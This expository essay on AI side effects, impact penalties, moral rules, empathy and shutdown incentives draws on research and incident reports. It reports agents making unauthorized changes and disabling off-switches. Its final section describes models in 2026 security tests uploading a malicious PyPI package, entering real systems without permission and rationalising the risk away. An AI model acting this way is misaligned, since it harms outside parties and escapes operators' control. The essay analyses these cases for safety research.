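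Logicians replaced thousands of frame axioms with one default rule, the law of inertia. A similar default for values is to leave things as they are unless the task requires a change. This makes sense because people have already arranged most of their surroundings to suit themselves, so a random change is more likely to be bad than good. But every task changes something, even if it is only how much milk is left, so the robot also has to judge which changes are worse.

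Language models that act for people still cause side effects. *VeriHarm-Bench* calls it "harmful success" when an agent completes a harmless request but also does harm, for example by deleting unrelated files. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In 15.2% of runs, the model changed something the user had not authorized. In one type of task, the user asks for a reply to a customer's email, and the mistake is to also comment on a linked internal ticket.

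Many of the unauthorized changes came from ambiguous requests, such as "Forward Alice's Q3 Plan email" when Alice had sent two. The models acted without asking in 38.8% of these runs, although they were instructed to ask. When the request was clear and the model completed it, only 4.1% of runs included an unauthorized change. Such a change isn't always harmful, and some users might welcome the comment on the ticket. Even so, the rate of unauthorized changes ranged from 5.5% to 25.9% across models that completed similar numbers of tasks.

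### A penalty for changing too much

One way to protect the vase without mentioning it is to penalize the robot for having a large effect on anything. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) measures an action's effect by how much it changes the robot's ability to achieve other goals, called auxiliary goals. This method is called attainable utility preservation.

For each auxiliary goal i, Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward the robot could expect if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as it could. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing. The penalty adds up the differences between acting and doing nothing:

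Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

To put the penalty on a standard scale, we divide it by the total the robot could achieve after doing nothing:

Scale(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

The robot then maximizes

R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

where R is the reward for the task and λ sets how cautious the robot is. Turner and colleagues use λ = 0.67 by default.

Suppose the coffee robot can go straight through the vase or take a slower route around it, and treat each route as a single action. With invented numbers and three auxiliary goals, the options are:

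| | Reward for coffee | Put flowers in the vase | Keep the floor dry | Reach the window | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Go straight | 1 | 0 | 4 | 11 | 10 + 6 + 1 = 17 |
| Go around | 0.9 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 0 + 0 + 1 = 1 |

The scale is 30. Going straight is worth 1 − 0.67 × 17/30 = 0.62, and going around is worth 0.9 − 0.67 × 1/30 = 0.88, so the robot goes around. But if the designer had thought only of the window, the scale would be 10 and both routes would have a penalty of 1. Going straight would then be worth 0.93 and going around 0.83, so the robot would go straight and break the vase.

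The designer may not have to choose the auxiliary goals well. Turner and colleagues generated them at random, by giving every possible state a random value, and found that as few as five were enough in small grid worlds. An ordinary learning agent pushed a crate into a corner from which nobody could retrieve it and bumped into a person. The best version of the new agent avoided the side effects in all five tests. Random goals can work because losing one ability often means losing others. For example, a robot that wrecks a machine can no longer use it for any of its purposes.

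This improves on listing vases, but the designers of the grid worlds had already decided that the states would represent the crate and the person, so a random goal could depend on either. A robot in a house needs a way to represent the vase as more than an obstacle, much as the cleaning robot with 256 states needed a way to represent a child.

The penalty also measures how far the robot's abilities change, which may have little to do with how much anyone minds. Suppose the robot can put a dripping cup on a shopping list or a signed will. Each is a single sheet of paper, so ruining one probably affects about as many random goals as ruining the other. To protect the will, someone has to supply a goal that depends on wills, or the robot has to know already that wills matter.

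Lindner and colleagues make a similar point with a chemical plant run by an AI system that receives a reward for production and a penalty for each kilogram of waste. If one reaction releases ten kilograms of harmless oxygen and an equally productive one releases one kilogram of poison, the system will choose the poison. Raising the penalty enough to prevent this would shut the plant down. The same kind of penalty would discourage the system from removing carbon dioxide from the air at no cost, although people would welcome this. Doing nothing isn't always a safe standard of comparison either, since a self-driving car that does nothing on a highway will crash.

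The designer could make the auxiliary goals reflect what people value, but Lindner and colleagues say how to specify this is still an open problem. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the penalty to language-model agents by replacing the auxiliary goals with scores from overseers, such as smaller models, so whoever selects the overseers decides what counts.

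### Moral rules and their exceptions

Horgan and Timmons (2009), in *What does the frame problem tell us about moral normativity?*, argue that the frame problem counts against using general moral principles instead of a list of objects to specify values. Cognitive scientists have often treated thinking as the manipulation of representations by rules that could be written as a computer program. This approach has persistently failed to solve the frame problem, which suggests that people don't judge relevance by following such rules. Horgan and Timmons think this also supports the claims that exceptionless general principles can't fully capture morality and that people can master morality without them.

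The principle "return what you have borrowed" can give the wrong answer when the owner of a borrowed kitchen knife turns up drunk and furious with a neighbour. We could add an exception for angry owners, but it would also apply to a chef who is only angry about being late for work. Applying each new exception depends on recognizing what kind of situation one is in, which is Wheeler's intercontext problem again.

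A utilitarian could reply that there is one exceptionless principle, to do whatever has the best consequences, and that the frame problem only makes it hard to apply. This is fair, because how people think doesn't settle what makes an action right. The argument therefore gives stronger support to claims about what it takes to master morality than to claims about morality itself.

Language models also weaken one of its premises. They run on ordinary computers and often pick out what is relevant, so the claim that no program could do this is no longer plausible. But the rules such a model follows exactly are for multiplying and adding numbers, and none of them is about knives or promises. A model could therefore handle the drunk owner well even if nobody could write down a moral principle that covers every case. This is the part of Horgan and Timmons's conclusion that matters most to designers,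 who shouldn't expect a list of rules, however long, to be enough.

### Noticing and being moved

In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, Railton (2020) defines sensitivity to ethical concerns as a reliable capacity to "detect and respond appropriately to" the features of a situation that matter ethically. Detecting and responding appropriately are two abilities, and an agent can have one without the other. A con artist notices at once that an elderly man is lonely and uses his loneliness to rob him. The man's grandson cares about him a great deal but doesn't notice that his grandfather has stopped opening his post.

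Telling the grandson about the post would probably be enough, but the con artist already knows the relevant fact and would need different priorities. Some tests of AI agents now distinguish these two kinds of failure. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) studies agents that damage correct work after someone falsely accuses them of a mistake. It separates agents that fail to recognize the evidence that their work was right from agents that make full use of that evidence and still do the damage.

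If judging relevance requires only learned knowledge, as Heylighen's account of language models suggests, designers can start with a capable model and then specify its values. The model already knows that people care about vases and wills, so a short instruction to avoid what the people affected would mind can cover many cases. Designers would still have to make the model's choices depend on that knowledge. This could be difficult, because a model, like a con artist, could know exactly what people cared about and not be moved by it.

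If judging relevance requires valence, meaning that the system responds to things as good or bad, designers can't build a neutral expert first and add the values later. Those responses would determine what the system notices, so shaping them would be part of specifying its values. A change meant to improve the system's manner could also stop it from noticing something. Emotion vectors affected blackmail and cheating in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which shows that such signals can affect conduct whether or not relevance requires them.

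If, as Ransom and Barth argue, a feeling can be apt only after the agent has recognized its situation, giving a robot more feelings won't help it realize that the sheet of paper is a will. If Jaeger and colleagues are right, no program can take over the whole task of deciding what matters, so people will have to keep defining the problems that machines solve.

### Where the values could come from

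Anthropic's constitution for Claude describes how the model should think and behave. It contains a few absolute prohibitions but relies mainly on the model's knowledge and judgment. It explains what the model should take into account and why, and leaves the weighing to the model. This approach suits Horgan and Timmons's picture of morality better than a rulebook would. It also depends on the model to judge what is relevant. A principle about considering third parties protects the knife owner's next victim only if the model realizes that there may be one. The document also has no effect unless developers train the model to act on it.

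Developers can instead train a system on people's judgments of its behavior, so that it learns a reward nobody could have written down. This reward reflects only what people notice. If they see only that the coffee arrived hot, they will approve of a robot that broke a vase while bringing it. Amodei and colleagues suggested learning a penalty for side effects separately from the task reward, and across many tasks. A painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture, so what one robot learns about furniture could help the other.

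Damasio and several colleagues think a machine needs more than knowledge of what people feel. In *Preventing antisocial robots*, Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023) argue that most work on artificial empathy teaches machines to recognize emotions or act sympathetically, but leaves out affect. They think this promotes the behaviour of a sociopath, who can tell that someone is in pain and doesn't mind. They propose a machine that is itself vulnerable and has full empathy. In Crable's *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, Damasio says such a machine has to plan as though whatever hurts or helps other people were happening to it too.

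Crable describes how designers might program the system to treat some internal variables as its "integrity" or "health" and keep them in balance, much as in homeostatic reinforcement learning. Undesired actions would upset the balance, and good ones would restore it. But someone has to decide which actions are undesired. If breaking a vase disturbs the robot's integrity only because a designer made it do so, the designer still has to think of the vase.

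The comparison with sociopaths also shows that vulnerability isn't enough. Human sociopaths have bodies that can be hurt and, as Crable notes, they fear consequences for themselves, but they lack a connection between other people's pain and their own. Similarly, the simulated agents helped a distressed partner only when its distress worsened their own state. So Christov-Moore and colleagues are right to ask for empathy as well as vulnerability, but empathy seems to matter more, and a direct reward for other people's welfare might be just as effective.

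Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who has criticized both LeCun's design and Silver and Sutton's, looks to the brain for a reward of this kind. He thinks a large part of the brain learns about the world from scratch, while a smaller, older part, including the hypothalamus and brainstem, provides inborn signals that steer the learning. The older part has no concept of a will, but it can react to simple cues, such as a cry or a smile. The learning part comes to predict these reactions and attaches them to more complicated thoughts. Byrnes wants researchers to work out which inborn signals produce compassion and a concern for norms in people, so that designers can build something similar into an AI system.

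This proposal builds on the idea that valence shapes what an agent notices, but it doesn't require a machine that can be hurt. It also explains how simple signals could come to cover things no designer anticipated. But nobody yet knows how the human signals work in enough detail to copy them, and Byrnes regards the problem as unsolved. Human steering signals also produce spite and envy, so designers would have to copy them selectively.

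### Whether needs would make a machine protect itself

A machine that needs to keep its internal state in balance may have a reason to resist being switched off. Threatening to shut it down for bad behaviour could make this worse, because the threat could give an AI system a reason to hide what it does, as Crable points out. If Jaeger and colleagues are right that an agent's own goals come from its effort to stay alive, any machine with goals of its own would also try to preserve itself.

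One reply is that needs aren't the source of the problem. Turner and colleagues observe that an agent can't earn reward for its task while it is off, so it has an incentive to avoid shutdown whatever the task is. If the coffee robot earns one point per cup and expects to make ten more, it would lose ten points by being switched off, even though it has no needs.

This shows that leaving out needs doesn't make a machine safe, but adding them could still do harm. Once the robot has made its last cup of coffee, it has no more coffee reward to lose by being switched off. A need to protect its battery would give it a second reason to stay on, and that reason would remain after the last cup, even if the designers gave it a different task.

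Designers can try to counter both reasons. Turner and colleagues' penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses, because a robot that escapes shutdown keeps abilities it would otherwise have lost. In one of their tests, the game ended early unless the agent disabled its off-switch. An agent penalized only for losses disabled the switch, while an agent with the full penalty left it alone, but only when it could look several steps ahead. The test took place in a tiny world with a single switch. It is much harder to be confident that a penalty would outweigh a strong need in a machine with many ways to avoid being switched off.

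### When the simulation was real

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into other organizations' systems during security tests. In each test, a model had to find a secret piece of text on a fictional company's computers. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access. The incidents help distinguish missing a relevant fact from giving it too little weight, because Anthropic reran parts of them with changes.

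In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library that programmers install software from. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used a password that one of them leaked to enter a security company's live database. The model wrote throughout that its surroundings were simulated.

The model seems to have known that it mattered whether the systems were real. Early on, it wrote that PyPI's bot protection "smells like the REAL internet". At the next step, it reasoned that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be a real attack and not acceptable, then decided that it was probably in a simulation.

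The model could also recognize the evidence. When Anthropic showed separate copies of it each result from the incident in isolation, the copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgment at only about 1% of its steps. The comparison is a little unfair because the copies were asked directly and, like the models in the car wash experiments, didn't have to think of the question themselves. But Anthropic also paused the original transcript and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it had committed to the upload, it acknowledged this in up to 88% of its answers. By step 250 the figure had fallen to about 15%, though the evidence had grown. So the model's failure to ask itself the question can't be the whole explanation.

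The clearest sign that the model gave the evidence too little weight comes from when it was about to commit to the upload. Adding signs that the system was real raised the share of reruns in which the model called it real or possibly real from about 11% to 88%. The model still acted outside the test environment in about 45% of these reruns, much as before. When the output included an explicit statement that the computer was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by the original route, but in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated place to upload it.

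The model therefore gave some weight to a certainty of real harm, but hardly any to a possibility. A small calculation shows why this is a mistake. Suppose that completing the test is worth 1 and attacking a real system costs 100. If the chance that the system is real is 5%, going ahead is worth

1 − 0.05 × 100 = −4

and the model should stop. At one point, Anthropic asked Mythos 5 for this chance and it answered 5%. Asked why it was continuing, it lowered its estimate to 1–2% or less. Here the plan seems to have influenced what the evidence appeared to mean, which is roughly the reverse of what a good sense of relevance should do.

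Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It found a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one and assumed that the company had agreed to take part. When asked, it usually said that the company was real. In reruns, it questioned only 1.5% of the time whether it had permission, but when Anthropic asked who had given permission, it always conceded that nobody had.

Further evidence that the company was real made almost no difference to Opus 4.7, which acted against the company in about two thirds of reruns either way. A banner saying access was not permitted reduced the rate to about 23%, with nearly all of those cases involving only reading, and a direct prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero. This looks like a failure to notice that permission was relevant. However, the banner and the prohibition also told the model what to do, so it may have obeyed without recognizing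 why permission mattered.

Anthropic's methods can't completely settle the question. The edited transcripts still contained the model's earlier harmful actions, and a model may simply continue what it has been doing. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of reruns when it came right before the next step, but in only 40% when it came three steps earlier. A tool that translates the model's internal activity into words found signs of "this is real" at 19% of the steps where the model mentioned a simulation. If the tool's output was accurate, the relevant fact was present in the model but didn't guide its actions. However, that output is sometimes made up.

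Fairly ordinary training seems to have helped later models. Anthropic had developed exercises in which a task is impossible for a legitimate reason and the model earns reward only by accepting failure. It left them out of the final version of Mythos 5, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy, and now thinks leaving them out was a mistake. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, the released model averaged about 4.1, and a version trained with a wider range of such exercises averaged about 2.8.

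This result supports using learned reward to shape what a system responds to, since nobody had to give the model needs or a body. It doesn't show whether the exercises improved the model's grasp of the evidence or changed the weight it gave to possible harm. Anthropic could test this by asking both versions of the model how likely it is that a system is real, then comparing how often each goes ahead at the same estimate.
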